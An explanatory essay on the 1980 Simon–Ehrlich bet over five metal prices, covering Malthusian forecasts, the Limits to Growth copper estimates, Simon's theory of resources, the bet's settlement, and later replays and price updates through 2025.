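# The Simon–Ehrlich Bet, the Simon Abundance Index and the Case Against Resource Exhaustion

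## What did Ehrlich and Simon disagree about?

Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich spent most of the 1970s arguing in print about whether a growing population will run short of food, fuel and minerals. In 1980 Simon, an economist who later taught at the University of Maryland, bet Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, that five metals would become cheaper over the next ten years, and Simon won. *The Simon Abundance Index* (Pooley and Tupy, 2018) extended Simon's side of the argument to 50 commodities. Gale Pooley is an economist, and Marian Tupy is an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

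Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. Biologists held him in high regard for other work. According to Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026), a paper he wrote with Peter Raven in 1964 introduced the idea of co-evolution, in which species such as caterpillars and the plants they eat drive one another's evolution. But the public knew him for his forecasts, and the dispute over them revived within days of his death. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, judged the warnings overstated but plausible when Ehrlich made them, since older scientists had said similar things. Ehrlich had expected England to vanish by 2000, and Kovarik recalled critics who enjoyed pointing out that it was still there. Ehrlich stood by his warnings, and said in 2009 that his most famous book had been "way too optimistic".

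### From Malthus to *The Population Bomb*

The argument goes back to the English clergyman Thomas Malthus and his *Essay on the Principle of Population* of 1798. Malthus assumed that people need food and that the attraction between the sexes will not fade. If nothing checks it, population then grows geometrically, multiplying by the same factor in each period, while food grows only arithmetically, by the same amount in each period. If both start at 1, and population doubles every 25 years while food gains one unit, after a century there are 16 units of people to 5 of food. The gap could never actually grow that wide, because people cannot live without food, so fewer births or more deaths must hold population down. The weak part of the argument is the claim about food. Malthus assumed that food could not grow any faster, and he thought even this rate generous, but he had no law of nature to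 support the assumption.

Neo-Malthusians extend this reasoning from food to the planet's resources in general. The best known of them was Ehrlich, whose *The Population Bomb* (1968) sold millions of copies. The book opens with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over" and forecasts that famines in the 1970s would kill hundreds of millions of people, whatever emergency programs governments started.

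Ehrlich reasoned that a population grows as long as births outnumber deaths. Modern medicine and insecticides had cut death rates in poor countries very fast, and birth rates had not fallen to match. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, the yearly death rate fell from 22 per thousand people in 1945 to 10 in 1954. World population was doubling about every 37 years, and the populations of some poor countries about every 20. Food production in poor countries had stopped keeping pace with population around 1958, and after bad harvests in 1965 and 1966 the average person on Earth had 2 percent less to eat. He concluded that growth could end only if people found ways to lower the birth rate or if war, famine and pestilence raised the death rate.

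Ehrlich wrote that if the optimists were right, the existing level of misery would last perhaps another two decades, and if the pessimists were right, massive famines would arrive "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's". He thought most of the evidence favored the pessimists. In the revised edition of 1971 he extended the famine forecast to include the 1980s, and he put deaths from starvation at ten million or more in every year of the 1970s. Famine on the scale he forecast did not come, largely because new varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests. Even in 1968, though, he thought that environmental damage might do more harm in the long run than any food shortage.

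Ehrlich ends *The Population Bomb* with a chapter on the possibility that he was wrong. He borrows from Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe choice because a mistaken believer loses nothing. If population control turned out to be unnecessary, Ehrlich reasoned, people would still be better fed, better housed and happier for it. That reasoning works only if reducing the population does no harm. Ehrlich's program had an obvious harm, since he wanted compulsion where voluntary methods failed, and Simon argued that everyone else loses a great deal when people are never born.

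### How long would the copper last?

Four years after Ehrlich forecast famine, *The Limits to Growth* (1972) also estimated when minerals would run out. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including Dennis Meadows and Jørgen Randers, wrote it for the Club of Rome, a European think tank.

The team first divided the known reserves of each mineral by a year's consumption. Known reserves of copper were 308 million tons, enough for 36 years at the rate of use at the time, about 8.6 million tons a year. But copper use was projected to grow by an average of 4.6 percent a year, which would shorten that period considerably.

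The formula is simple enough to derive. Call the number of years at constant use *s*, and the growth rate *r*. If consumption starts at *C* tons a year and grows continuously at the rate *r*, then after *T* years the world has used *C*(e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r* tons. The reserves are *s* × *C* tons. Set the two equal, and *C* drops out:

*T* = ln(*r* × *s* + 1) / *r*

For copper, *r* × *s* is 0.046 × 36, or 1.656. The natural logarithm of 2.656 is 0.977, and dividing by 0.046 gives 21 years. The team then supposed that new discoveries multiplied the reserves by five. At constant use, copper would then last 180 years instead of 36. With growing use, it would last only 48 years instead of 21, because by then the world would be consuming copper about nine times as fast as at the start. The calculation is mathematically correct in showing that even a large addition to a fixed store adds little time when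 use grows exponentially.

Counted from 1970, the two dates for copper are 1991 and 2018. Both passed without copper running out, and *Simon Abundance Index Launch on Monday at the Cato Institute* (2019), from the libertarian magazine Reason, treats the figures as a failed prediction. They did fail as a forecast for copper, but the MIT team considered more than this calculation. They wrote that real availability would depend on ore grades, mining technology, prices and substitutes, and they built a computer model that included these factors. Their example was chromium, whose reserves would last about 400 years at constant use and 95 at growing use. In the model, better mining technology keeps the price low for decades. Then technology falls behind, the price climbs, and buyers use less and switch to other metals. After 125 years mining has almost stopped, with about 5 percent of the chromium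 still in the ground and too expensive to extract. Doubling the initial reserves adds only 20 years.

The team forecast that most of the important nonrenewable resources would be "extremely costly" in a hundred years, or by about 2072, if demand kept growing exponentially. According to the Club of Rome, the message was that growth as a whole would probably reach its limit not much beyond 2100.

The copper calculation is weak because it relies on reserves, which are only the known part of a mineral stock that companies can extract at a profit with today's prices and technology. The physical stock is all of the material in the Earth's crust, including what nobody has found or could afford to mine. A seam of copper ore too poor to be worth mining belongs to the physical stock but not to the reserves. If the price of copper doubles, or an engineer finds a cheaper way to process poor ore, the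 seam joins the reserves, although the amount of copper in the crust hasn't changed. Reserves can therefore rise as well as fall, even though mining only reduces the physical stock. According to US Geological Survey figures cited by Reason, known copper reserves were 830 million tons in 2018. Identified deposits of all kinds held about 2.1 billion tons, and geologists estimated a further 3.5 billion in undiscovered deposits. Even those totals exclude the copper thinly scattered in ordinary rock. The MIT team multiplied reserves by five to allow for discoveries, but any multiplier would have been an assumption.

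### Simon's reply

In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981, enlarged in 1996), Simon argued that people want copper for what it does, such as carrying electricity. He thought the test of whether it is becoming scarce is what people have to pay, not how many tons are in the ground.

The nominal price of a good is its price in the money of the day. The real price is the nominal price adjusted for inflation, usually with a consumer price index, which tracks the cost of a typical household's purchases. Suppose a kilogram of tin costs $10 in one year and $12 ten years later. The nominal price has risen by 20 percent. If consumer prices have risen by 50 percent over those ten years, the later price is worth only $8 in the first year's money, so the real price has fallen by 20 percent. Economists use the real price to judge whether tin has become scarcer.

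Simon's theory of what happens to that price has four steps:

1. More people with higher incomes want more of a material, and its price goes up.
2. The higher price gives users a reason to get by with less, to recycle scrap or to switch to a substitute. It also gives prospectors and inventors a reason to look for new supplies.
3. Most of those who look for a solution fail, and they bear the loss. Some succeed.
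4. Other people can copy what the successful ones have learned, and the knowledge does not wear out. The price ends up lower than it was before the shortage began.

One of Simon's examples was energy, where people moved from wood to coal, then to oil and later to nuclear power. In his theory, population growth adds to demand and so causes more shortages, but it also provides "more people to solve these problems", as he put it in a 1981 passage that Pooley and Tupy quote. This is why the ultimate resource in the title of his book is people. He noted that human labor was the one important resource whose price had kept rising.

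Simon put two limits on this. He agreed that extra people are a burden in the short run, because children need food and schooling for years before they produce anything, and he expected temporary shortages from bad weather, war and politics. He also thought the process needs economic freedom and secure property, since people will not search for solutions if they cannot profit from them. As evidence he pointed to divided countries such as North and South Korea, which began with similar populations and cultures and ended with very different standards of living.

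The first three steps are ordinary economics, and few neo-Malthusians would have to reject them. They also appear in the MIT team's chromium model, where the price rises and buyers economize and turn to other metals. The disagreement is over the fourth step. In the model, technology holds costs down for a long time but eventually fails to, whereas in Simon's theory it always succeeds, given enough time. The first three steps don't settle this, because a substitute can stop a price rise and still cost more than the original material did when it was plentiful.

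Simon based the fourth step mainly on the historical record. He held that raw material prices had fallen over the long run on every reasonable measure, and that this trend could be projected forward, whereas his opponents treated it as luck. In *Resources and Population*, written for physicists in 1996, he conceded that his view offends common sense, since a stock that people draw on ought to shrink. He replied that daily experience is a poor guide in economics, as it is in physics at high speeds. Ehrlich was not persuaded. Simon quotes him as saying that such ideas are, for a scientist, in the same class as the belief that Jack Frost makes the ice patterns on a window.

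### Three claims in one argument

Much of the disagreement is hard to follow because it involved at least three claims, and people on both sides switched between them without always noticing.

One claim is that particular materials will soon run short. Examples are the 1968 famine forecast and the estimate that copper would last 21 years. These claims have dates, so anyone can check them by waiting. The 1980 bet tested a claim of this kind on five metals over ten years.

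Another claim is that population growth makes resources scarcer. Waiting to see what happens to prices is not enough to test this, because if copper becomes cheaper while the population grows, the extra people may have caused the fall, or copper might have become even cheaper without them. Simon and his opponents also disagreed less on this than their language suggests, since he accepted that the short-run effects of population growth are bad. In 1996 he reported that most population economists had come to think the effect was neutral over the first few decades, and that he was still in a minority in stressing long-run benefits.

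The remaining claim is that growth must end eventually. Ehrlich argued for it with a calculation he called absurd. If the population kept doubling every 37 years, in about 900 years there would be 60 million billion people, roughly 100 for every square yard of the Earth's surface, oceans included. Simon denied that growth had any meaningful limit. But he also wrote that the choice between seeing the world as a closed system and as an open one "is not subject to scientific test", and he believed this choice was the root of the whole disagreement.

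These claims can be true or false separately. Copper could stay cheap for the rest of the century even if growth in the use of materials had to stop later. Ehrlich moved from one claim to another within a few lines. After showing that the population could not keep doubling for 900 years, he wrote that the next nine would "probably tell the story", although the arithmetic does not show what will happen in any particular nine years. Simon went the other way, inferring from two centuries of falling prices that they could fall forever.

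## How did the 1980 bet work, and what did its result measure?

Nobody could check Ehrlich's forecast about England until 2000, and Simon wanted a bet that people could settle sooner. His 1980 article in *Science* against the neo-Malthusians drew one of the largest batches of angry letters in the magazine's history, according to John Tierney's 1990 article on the bet. The opening of Tierney's article appears in Afflictor's *He Argues That Population Growth Constitutes Not A Crisis*.

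Simon issued the challenge in another journal, Social Science Quarterly, where he complained that Ehrlich made wild forecasts and faced no consequences when they were wrong. He offered to bet $10,000 that the cost of raw materials outside government control "will not rise in the long run". Whoever took the bet could choose the materials and any end date more than a year away.

Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues in Berkeley, the ecologist John Harte and John Holdren, who later became President Obama's science adviser. Ehrlich replied that they wanted to take up the offer "before other greedy people jump in" (quoted in *ECON*, an online account of the bet). They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. In Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), Hannah Ritchie finds it odd that Ehrlich agreed to bet on materials, because much of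 his work was about food.

Simon then cut the stake to $1,000, saying the principle mattered, not the amount. Ehrlich's side complained, but the change saved them more than $5,000.

### The terms

On paper, Ehrlich's side bought $200 worth of each metal at the prices of 29 September 1980. The two sides would price the same quantities again on 29 September 1990. If the basket's inflation-adjusted price had risen, Simon would pay Ehrlich's side the difference, and if it had fallen, they would pay him. Only the total counted, so a large rise in one metal's price could have outweighed falls in the other four.

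The two sides finalized the contract on 6 October 1980. According to Pooley and Tupy on the website Human Progress, a clause would void the bet if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990. American troops were in Saudi Arabia on that date after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, but the war with Iraq did not begin until January 1991.

Ehrlich's side could lose at most the full value of the basket, about $1,580 in 1990 money, because prices cannot fall below zero, but Simon's potential loss had no limit. If real prices had tripled, he would have owed about $3,160.

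### What the cheque measured

In October 1990 Simon received a cheque for $576.07 in the mail from California. Ehrlich's wife Anne had signed it, and the envelope also held a sheet of metal prices but no note.

The amount is easy to check:

1. The basket cost $1,000 in September 1980.
2. The US consumer price index rose from 84.0 in September 1980 to 132.7 in September 1990, or by 58 percent. The basket therefore had to cost $1,580 in 1990 to keep its real price.
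3. It actually cost $1,003.93, a figure that Pooley and Tupy give in Cato Unbound, the Cato Institute's online journal.
4. The difference is $1,580.00 − $1,003.93 = $576.07.

The cheque matches to the cent, so the bettors must have used 58 percent for inflation. With no change in real prices, the basket would have cost $1,580. It cost $576.07 less, so its real price fell by about 36 percent (576.07 / 1,580 = 0.3646).

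Pooley and Tupy's 2018 paper on the index gives the fall as 57.6 percent, which is the cheque divided by the original $1,000. This divides 1990 dollars by 1980 dollars, so it counts ten years of inflation as part of the fall in price. If the real price had fallen by 57.6 percent, the basket would have cost about $670 in 1990, and the cheque would have been for about $910. Pooley and Tupy give the correct figure, 36 percent, in both later articles, and it also appears in Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet*. The Cato Unbound essay slightly misstates inflation as 57.4 percent, a rate at which Ehrlich would have owed $570.07.

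Other accounts make similar mistakes. Ritchie writes that if copper fell by 24 percent, Ehrlich owed 24 percent of $200, or $48. That is the loss in 1980 dollars, which adds up to about $365 over the five metals. The payment was $576 because the bettors settled in 1990 dollars. A radio account on Public Radio Tulsa's site gives the average fall in the metals' prices as 50 percent.

The quantities in the bet have also been misreported. In 2006, the critic Caleb Crain noted on his blog, Steamthing, that an online list had Ehrlich buying 229.1 pounds of tin for $200. Tin cost $8.46 a pound in 1980, so $200 bought less than 24 pounds, and the list's decimal point is probably one place off.

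Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, make a more important mistake when they write that all five metals became cheaper even before adjusting for inflation. The basket's nominal price rose from $1,000 in 1980 to $1,003.93 in 1990, so at least one metal must have become more expensive. On Ritchie's yearly averages, copper became about 20 percent cheaper in real terms and nickel only slightly cheaper. Because prices in general rose 58 percent, both metals cost more in cash than in 1980.

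The real prices of all five metals fell, but very unevenly. Tin and tungsten each lost more than 60 percent. With $200 of each in the basket, those two metals accounted for at least $240 of the total loss of about $365 in 1980 dollars, or roughly two-thirds of Simon's win.

### Why the metals became cheaper

In 1980 metal prices were unusually high. The revolution in Iran had set off the second oil shock of the 1970s, and mining and refining metal takes a lot of energy. Crain found in government price records that tin was at a historic high in 1980, that chromium had reached one in the late 1970s, and that nickel had peaked around then too. He compared buying metals that year to buying stock in September 1929. Afterwards the price of oil fell and the world economy went into recession. Both affected all five metals, but factors specific to each metal also affected its price.

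**Tin** had a cartel, the International Tin Council, founded in 1956, which included the governments of both producing and consuming countries. It set a floor and a ceiling for the price and gave each producing country a quota. The manager of its buffer stock bought and sold tin to keep the price between the two limits. According to The Northern Miner's *The tin metal scheme that went wrong*, tin rose from $3,700 a ton after 1972 to $16,700 in 1981–82.

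The high price led miners outside the arrangement to open rich new deposits in the Brazilian Amazon, and by the end of the decade Brazil produced about a quarter of the world's tin. It also led packagers to switch to aluminum and plastic. The council kept buying tin to support the price until it ran out of money, and on 24 October 1985 the price fell by half (Crabtree, Pearce and Duffy, *The Great Tin Crash*, 1990). Mines closed from Bolivia to Cornwall, and thousands of miners lost their jobs. In 1990 a pound of tin cost $3.86, 54 percent less than in 1980, or about 71 percent less after adjusting for inflation.

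Simon had offered to bet on materials that governments did not control, so strictly speaking, tin perhaps shouldn't have been in the basket.

**Copper** supplies were tight in the late 1970s, prices were high, and mining companies expanded. In 1980 a five-month strike hit American producers. World mine output was reaching a peak when a sharp recession began in 1981, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Metal Prices in the United States Through 2010* (2013). The glut held prices down for five years, and about a third of American mine production shut down. Few companies invested in new mines while prices were low, so supplies were tight again from 1987 to 1990. The bet therefore ended in a good period for copper producers, but copper was still about 20 percent cheaper in real terms than in 1980.

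Technology also helped lower copper prices. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet*, written by a former metals trader, gives most of the credit to a process that dissolves copper out of oxide ores with acid and recovers the metal with an electric current. Miners had long known of huge oxide deposits but had no cheap way to use them. The process eventually supplied about 40 percent of the new copper refined in the United States. Fiber optics and satellites also replaced some copper wire. But the Geological Survey's history of copper prices in the 1980s is mostly about the recession and the glut.

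**Tungsten** is a very hard metal used in cutting tools and light bulb filaments. The same trader attributes the fall in its price to exports from China, which was opening up to trade, and to the collapse of the Soviet Union. Chinese exports are a plausible cause, but the Soviet Union did not break up until the end of 1991, more than a year after the bet ended, so its collapse cannot have affected the result. Fluorescent lights and hard ceramics were also replacing tungsten in some uses.

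Simon came closest to losing on **chromium and nickel**. Both go mainly into stainless steel, and steelmakers were buying heavily from 1987 to 1989. According to the Geological Survey, ferrochromium, the alloy that steelmakers use, cost $1,609 per ton of chromium content in 1989, about 10 percent more than in 1980 after inflation. In 1990 it cost $1,017, 34 percent less than in 1980, after producers had added more capacity than the steel industry needed. Ritchie's own price series also shows that Ehrlich would have won on both metals if the bet had ended in 1989.

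How far chromium's price fell by 1990 depends on the product. Ritchie's series shows only a slight drop, while the Survey's price for pure chromium metal went from $7,682 a ton to $6,575, a fall of about 46 percent after inflation. The Survey's specialist wrote that chromium prices "fluctuate, often for no apparent reason".

### How much of it was luck?

The trader at the Adam Smith Institute thinks Simon did not win by luck. Nobody in 1980 could have predicted which new process, failed cartel or new exporter would bring prices down. But such things happen regularly, he argues, and Simon was betting they would continue.

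Tin supports Simon best. Its high price brought in new producers and drove customers to substitutes, and then the price collapsed, much as in his theory. But the International Tin Council had been keeping as much as a quarter of a year's output off the market, so part of the shortage was artificial. The collapse is therefore weaker evidence of what happens when the ore itself gets harder to find.

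The history of copper partly supports Simon. High prices brought new mines and better methods, but low prices then closed mines and brought on the next shortage. Such a cycle can repeat for a long time without any trend. In *Betting the Future of the Planet*, a chapter of his history of the bet, Sabin (2013) sees the real insight in Simon's victory as the dynamic relationship between scarcity and abundance. That is a weaker claim than Simon's, which was that each shortage leaves people better off than if it had never happened.

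The recession's effect on metal prices had nothing to do with ingenuity, because factories buy less metal in a slump whatever inventors are doing. The fall in oil prices is harder to classify. For the metals it was luck, but it came partly from higher energy efficiency, which is the sort of response Simon had in mind.

Sabin thinks Simon might have lost if the bet had not begun after a decade of mostly rising metal prices, and reruns over other decades give a much more even result. Simon didn't rig the timing, though. He let Ehrlich choose the metals and the length of the bet, and Ehrlich was free to decline. The start near a price peak was not pure coincidence either, because forecasts of scarcity are most convincing when prices have just risen, which is also when a bet on further rises is most likely to lose.

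The starting date does affect how much of Simon's theory the bet tested. The fourth step of his theory was that the price ends up lower than *before* the shortage began. The bet compared 1990 with 1980, when prices were already high, so Simon could win if they merely returned to their level before the shortage. A comparison with the years before the oil shocks is fairer, and the evidence from it is mixed. Tin was about a third cheaper in real terms in 1990 than in 1969, but pure chromium metal cost about the same as in 1971.

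Ten years was also a short time to test either side's view, since Simon's offer was about the long run and Ehrlich warned of the planet's gradual decline. Kiel and colleagues list other things that can move metal prices over a decade, including the business cycle, political upheaval in producing countries, cartels and speculation, and most of these occurred in the 1980s. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, so the result refutes the view that such growth must make metals more expensive within ten years, which is roughly what Ehrlich's side had bet on.

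### After the cheque

Losing did not change Ehrlich's mind. Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, quoted his reaction in a newspaper column, Meadows (1991). He said the bet meant nothing and compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and remarks, on passing the tenth floor, how well things are going. He still expected the metals to become more expensive eventually, but called that a minor point. He was most worried about the planet's shrinking capacity to absorb the damage people do to it.

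The complaint about the metals is partly fair, since a price can fall for ten years and rise later. But Ehrlich had accepted the test, and his side had picked the metals and the date. If the planet's capacity to absorb damage mattered most, metal prices were a poor thing to bet on in 1980, whether they rose or fell.

Meadows thought Ehrlich might have done better to bet on a physical measure, such as the grade of ore that companies mine or the effort it takes to find the next deposit, though she said such figures were hard to find. She thought the bet had not settled anything or changed any minds.

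Meadows reported that Simon had renewed the challenge for $20,000, and Aid Thoughts' *All bets are off* cites an article in The Economist about his offer to go "double or quits" for any future date. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider responded by proposing a bet on environmental trends instead of metal prices, but the two sides never agreed on terms.

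## Would Simon have won in other decades?

Simon and Ehrlich never held their rematch, but the U.S. Geological Survey has yearly prices for all five metals back to 1900, so anyone can rerun the bet over another period. Several economists have done so, and they disagree about who usually wins. Ehrlich wins 30 to 63 percent of the reruns, depending on the study.

The earliest replays of the bet over other periods favored Simon. A 2005 article by McClintick and Emmett, quoted by Kiel and colleagues, found that he would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins, and also a single bet on the whole century. The economist Mark Perry found that Simon would have won again from 1990 to 2000.

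Kiel and colleagues thought this left out most of the possible bets. They tested every ten-year period on record, from 1900–1910 to 1998–2008, for a total of 99. For each one, they put equal dollar amounts into each metal, as Ehrlich's side had, and adjusted for consumer prices. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the bets, with an average return of 12.8 percent. Over 25 years, the results were similar. He would have won 59.5 percent of 84 bets, with an average return of 15.0 percent. The decade he bet on was among his 15 worst.

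Pooley and Tupy answered in 2020 with data to 2019, which gave them 110 ten-year bets. They adjusted commodity prices by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers instead of by consumer prices, so Simon wins whenever the basket takes fewer hours of work to buy than it did ten years before. On that measure he won 54.2 percent of the time. When they dropped every bet that ended while the United States was at war, he won 69.9 percent of the remaining 73.

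At Our World in Data, Ritchie went back to adjusting for consumer prices, but treated each metal as a separate bet and compared prices only by calendar decade (1920 against 1930, for example). Simon and Ehrlich each won about half of these bets.

*Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) is the most elaborate replay of the bet. Emmett had co-written the 2005 study that found Simon would have won in five decades out of ten. He and Grabowski treat the bet as a short sale, in which an investor sells something he doesn't own and hopes to buy it back at a lower price. Simon had in effect promised to sell Ehrlich's side a fixed quantity of metals in 1990 at their 1980 price plus inflation. Emmett and Grabowski ask whether Ehrlich could have built a better portfolio with only the information available in 1980. They find that he could have, and that with careful choices he should win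 such a bet more often than not.

According to the economics blog post *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), Emmett and Grabowski found that Ehrlich would still have lost in the 1980s with a wider spread of resources, but by a few hundred dollars less. They think Simon was the one who should have insisted on a wide spread, because he believed that resources in general were getting cheaper, and the prices of any five can move against the general trend. They also simulated many random price histories modeled on the past and settled the bet in each. Simon won 37 percent of them and Ehrlich 63 percent.

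| Replay | Period | Price adjusted by | Bets | Ehrlich wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 1900–2008 | consumer prices | 99 of ten years | 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues | 1900–2008 | consumer prices | 84 of 25 years | 59.5% |
| Pooley and Tupy | 1900–2019 | blue-collar pay | 110 of ten years | 45.8% |
| Pooley and Tupy, without war years | 1900–2019 | blue-collar pay | 73 of ten years | 30.1% |
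| Our World in Data | since 1900 | consumer prices | each metal, by calendar decade | about half |
| Emmett and Grabowski | simulated | simulated prices | repeated at random | 63% |

### Consumer prices or wages

Most of the gap between the first and third rows comes from whether the basket's price is adjusted for consumer prices or for pay. The cash price of the five-metal basket rose about 30-fold between 1900 and 2019. Consumer prices rose about as much, so the basket's real price was roughly the same in both years. Blue-collar pay rose 236-fold, so the hours of work needed to buy the basket fell by 87 percent.

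Spread over twelve decades, this means pay outran consumer prices by about 19 percent in a typical decade. A basket whose real price rises 10 percent therefore counts as a win for Ehrlich in Kiel and colleagues' analysis but for Simon in Pooley and Tupy's. As a rough check, Ehrlich's average gain of 12.8 percent becomes a loss of about 5 percent when 1.128 is divided by 1.19. Pooley and Tupy found that he lost 2.2 percent on average.

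It is sensible to measure metal prices against either consumer prices or pay, but the 1980 contract used consumer prices, so a count of how often Simon would have won *that* bet has to use them too. If metal prices are measured against pay, Simon can win even when metals don't get cheaper compared with other goods.

### Dropping the war years

Pooley and Tupy apply the original contract's war clause to every bet that ended during the two world wars, Korea, Vietnam or the War on Terror, which removes 37 of the 110 bets. Simon won about 60 of the 110 and 51 of the remaining 73, so the removed bets included only about nine of his wins and 28 of Ehrlich's.

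There is a case for excluding bets that ended in wartime. Armies buy a lot of tungsten and copper, so wartime prices reflect military demand more than the scarcity of ore. But the War on Terror began in 2001, just before a long rise in metal prices that had much more to do with Chinese construction than with Afghanistan. The United States has not declared war since the Second World War, so a stricter definition of wartime would exclude only the bets that ended during the two world wars. And if wartime demand is a reason to exclude a bet, so is a recession like the one that helped Simon in the early 1980s.

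### Where the record stops

The results also depend on the year the data end, even though the record covers more than a century. In 2009, Kiel and colleagues circulated an earlier version of their study with prices only to 2007. Ehrlich won 61.2 percent of its 98 ten-year bets, with an average return of 10.5 percent. The published version adds one bet, on 1998 to 2008, and the average return rises to 12.8 percent.

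The returns on the 98 bets add up to about 1,029 percent and those on the 99 to about 1,267 percent, so the added bet returned roughly 240 percent, nearly a fifth of Ehrlich's total gain. That was his best decade in the whole record, and the study happened to end there. McClintick and Emmett wrote about the twentieth century, so their study ended before the boom started.

### Are 99 decades 99 tests?

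Kiel and colleagues write that Ehrlich would have won "by a wide margin". That would be fair if the 99 bets were independent tests. A fair coin tossed 99 times lands heads 61 or more times only about 1.4 percent of the time, so 61 wins for Ehrlich would then be good evidence that real metal prices tend to rise.

But the 99 bets overlap. The bets on 1900 to 1910 and 1901 to 1911 share nine of their ten years, and one sudden jump in the price of tin affects ten bets in a row. The 108 years contain only ten decades that don't overlap, and only four such periods of 25 years. Overlapping periods add a little information, because the result no longer depends on the choice of starting year, but the effective number of independent tests is much closer to ten than to 99. A fair coin tossed ten times gives six or more heads 38 percent of the time. Simon and Ehrlich would each have won five of McClintick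 and Emmett's ten separate decades.

The same goes for Pooley and Tupy's 110 bets, and for their 73.

### Why the basket favors Ehrlich

The bet's design also favored Ehrlich, which neither side seems to have noticed. His side put the same number of dollars into each metal. Suppose the basket held $100 each of two metals, and over ten years one doubled in price while the other halved. The first would be worth $200 and the second $50, so the basket would have gained 25 percent, from $200 to $250, although the two price changes were exact opposites.

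If both metals return to their original prices over the next ten years, the one that had doubled halves and the one that had halved doubles. Ehrlich would gain 25 percent again on a new bet with $100 in each metal, so he would win both bets even though both prices ended where they started.

An equal-dollar basket gains value on average even when prices have no trend, because a price can rise by more than 100 percent but can't fall by more than 100 percent, so the winners outweigh the losers. The more prices swing, the bigger the effect. The logarithm of a metal's price change over ten years is usually assumed to follow a bell curve. If its standard deviation is *s* and prices have no trend, the average value of the basket after ten years is its starting value times e^(*s*²/2). For *s* = 0.49, which means that a metal ends a typical decade within a factor of about 1.6 of its starting price,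 the average gain is 12.8 percent.

That equals Ehrlich's average return in Kiel and colleagues' study. The value of *s* was chosen to match it, so the match proves nothing by itself, but swings of that size are normal for metals. The price of tin fell by 71 percent in the 1980s.

The effect also raises the number of bets he wins. If five trendless metals swing that much independently, the basket ends up higher about 65 percent of the time. If their prices have a correlation of 0.5, it does so about 55 percent of the time. Kiel and colleagues' 61.6 percent lies between the two, which is roughly what one would expect if the real prices of the five metals had no trend.

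Ritchie's design avoids the basket's bias because a bet on a single metal involves no averaging. Her even split is also consistent with trendless prices. Emmett and Grabowski's 63 percent adds less evidence than it appears to, because a simulation modeled on past prices will reproduce the swings in those prices, and replaying the bet on its original terms also brings in the basket's bias.

Neither man had predicted flat prices.

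The bettors could easily have removed the bias by multiplying the five price ratios together and taking the fifth root, which gives an average where a doubling and a halving cancel out.

### Bets made in 2010 and 2015

None of the replays reaches the 2020s. Copper, nickel and tin trade on the London Metal Exchange, so their yearly averages are easy to compare. The World Bank's *Commodities Price Data (The Pink Sheet)* (2026) includes the prices for 2025. American consumer prices rose by about 19 percent from 2010 to 2020 and by about 36 percent from 2015 to 2025.

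| Dollars per ton | 2010 | 2020 | Real change | 2015 | 2025 | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 7,500 | 6,200 | −31% | 5,500 | 9,900 | +33% |
| Nickel | 21,800 | 13,800 | −47% | 11,900 | 15,200 | −6% |
| Tin | 20,400 | 17,100 | −29% | 16,100 | 34,100 | +56% |

Simon would have won a bet made in 2010. With $200 in each metal, copper, nickel and tin alone would have put him about $214 ahead in 2010 dollars. Ehrlich could have caught up only if chromium and tungsten had gained an average of more than 50 percent after inflation, and neither came near that.

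Ehrlich wins the bet made in 2015. He is about $165 ahead on the same three metals. Simon would have won only if chromium and tungsten had lost about 41 percent of their real value, or about a fifth of their nominal price. The nominal prices of tungsten and ferrochromium were both higher in 2025 than in 2015.

The two bets started only five years apart. Metals were expensive in 2010, as they had been in 1980, this time after years of Chinese demand. By 2015 they were in a slump.

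### The five metals since 2021

In 2025 the five metals went in different directions, and mostly for reasons that had little to do with how much ore was left.

China mines almost 80 percent of the world's tungsten. In February 2025 it put export controls on some tungsten products, and by the end of the year the price of tungsten concentrate in Rotterdam had risen from $266 to $551 a unit (about 8 kilograms of tungsten), according to Saloum (2026) in the U.S. Geological Survey's *Tungsten*. Copper was heading for a record average price for the year in New York of $4.80 a pound, which analysts attributed mainly to uncertainty over American tariffs, according to Flanagan (2026) in *Copper*. Nickel kept getting cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *Nickel*, reports a surplus every year since 2022, as Indonesia opened new operations and Australian mines shut because of low prices. Tin rose 10 percent in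 London in 2025 but was only slightly above its 2021 price, according to Friedline (2026) in *Tin*.

Whether chromium became cheaper depends on the product. Of the three products listed in *Chromium* (Schulte 2026), the ore and ferrochromium became cheaper in 2025, while the pure metal became more expensive.

These yearly averages are enough for a short bet, from 2021 to 2025:

| | 2021 | 2025 | $200 becomes | Source |
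|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten concentrate, $ per unit | 225 | 380 | $338 | Saloum |
| Copper, cents per pound | 422.5 | 440 | $208 | Flanagan |
| Nickel, $ per ton | 18,476 | 15,000 | $162 | Stewart |
| Tin, cents per pound | 1,478 | 1,500 | $203 | Friedline |
| Chromium metal, $ per pound | 4.23 | 5.90 | $279 | Schulte |
| *or* ferrochromium, $ per pound | 1.50 | 1.60 | $213 | Schulte |
| *or* chromium ore, $ per ton | 199 | 290 | $291 | Schulte |

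Consumer prices rose by about 19 percent over the four years, so the $1,000 basket has to reach about $1,190 for Ehrlich to break even. The winner depends on which form of chromium is priced. With chromium metal the basket comes to $1,190, a tie. With ferrochromium it comes to $1,125 and Simon wins, and with chromium ore it comes to $1,203 and Ehrlich wins. Of the other four metals, only tungsten rose faster than inflation, and its rise kept the result close.

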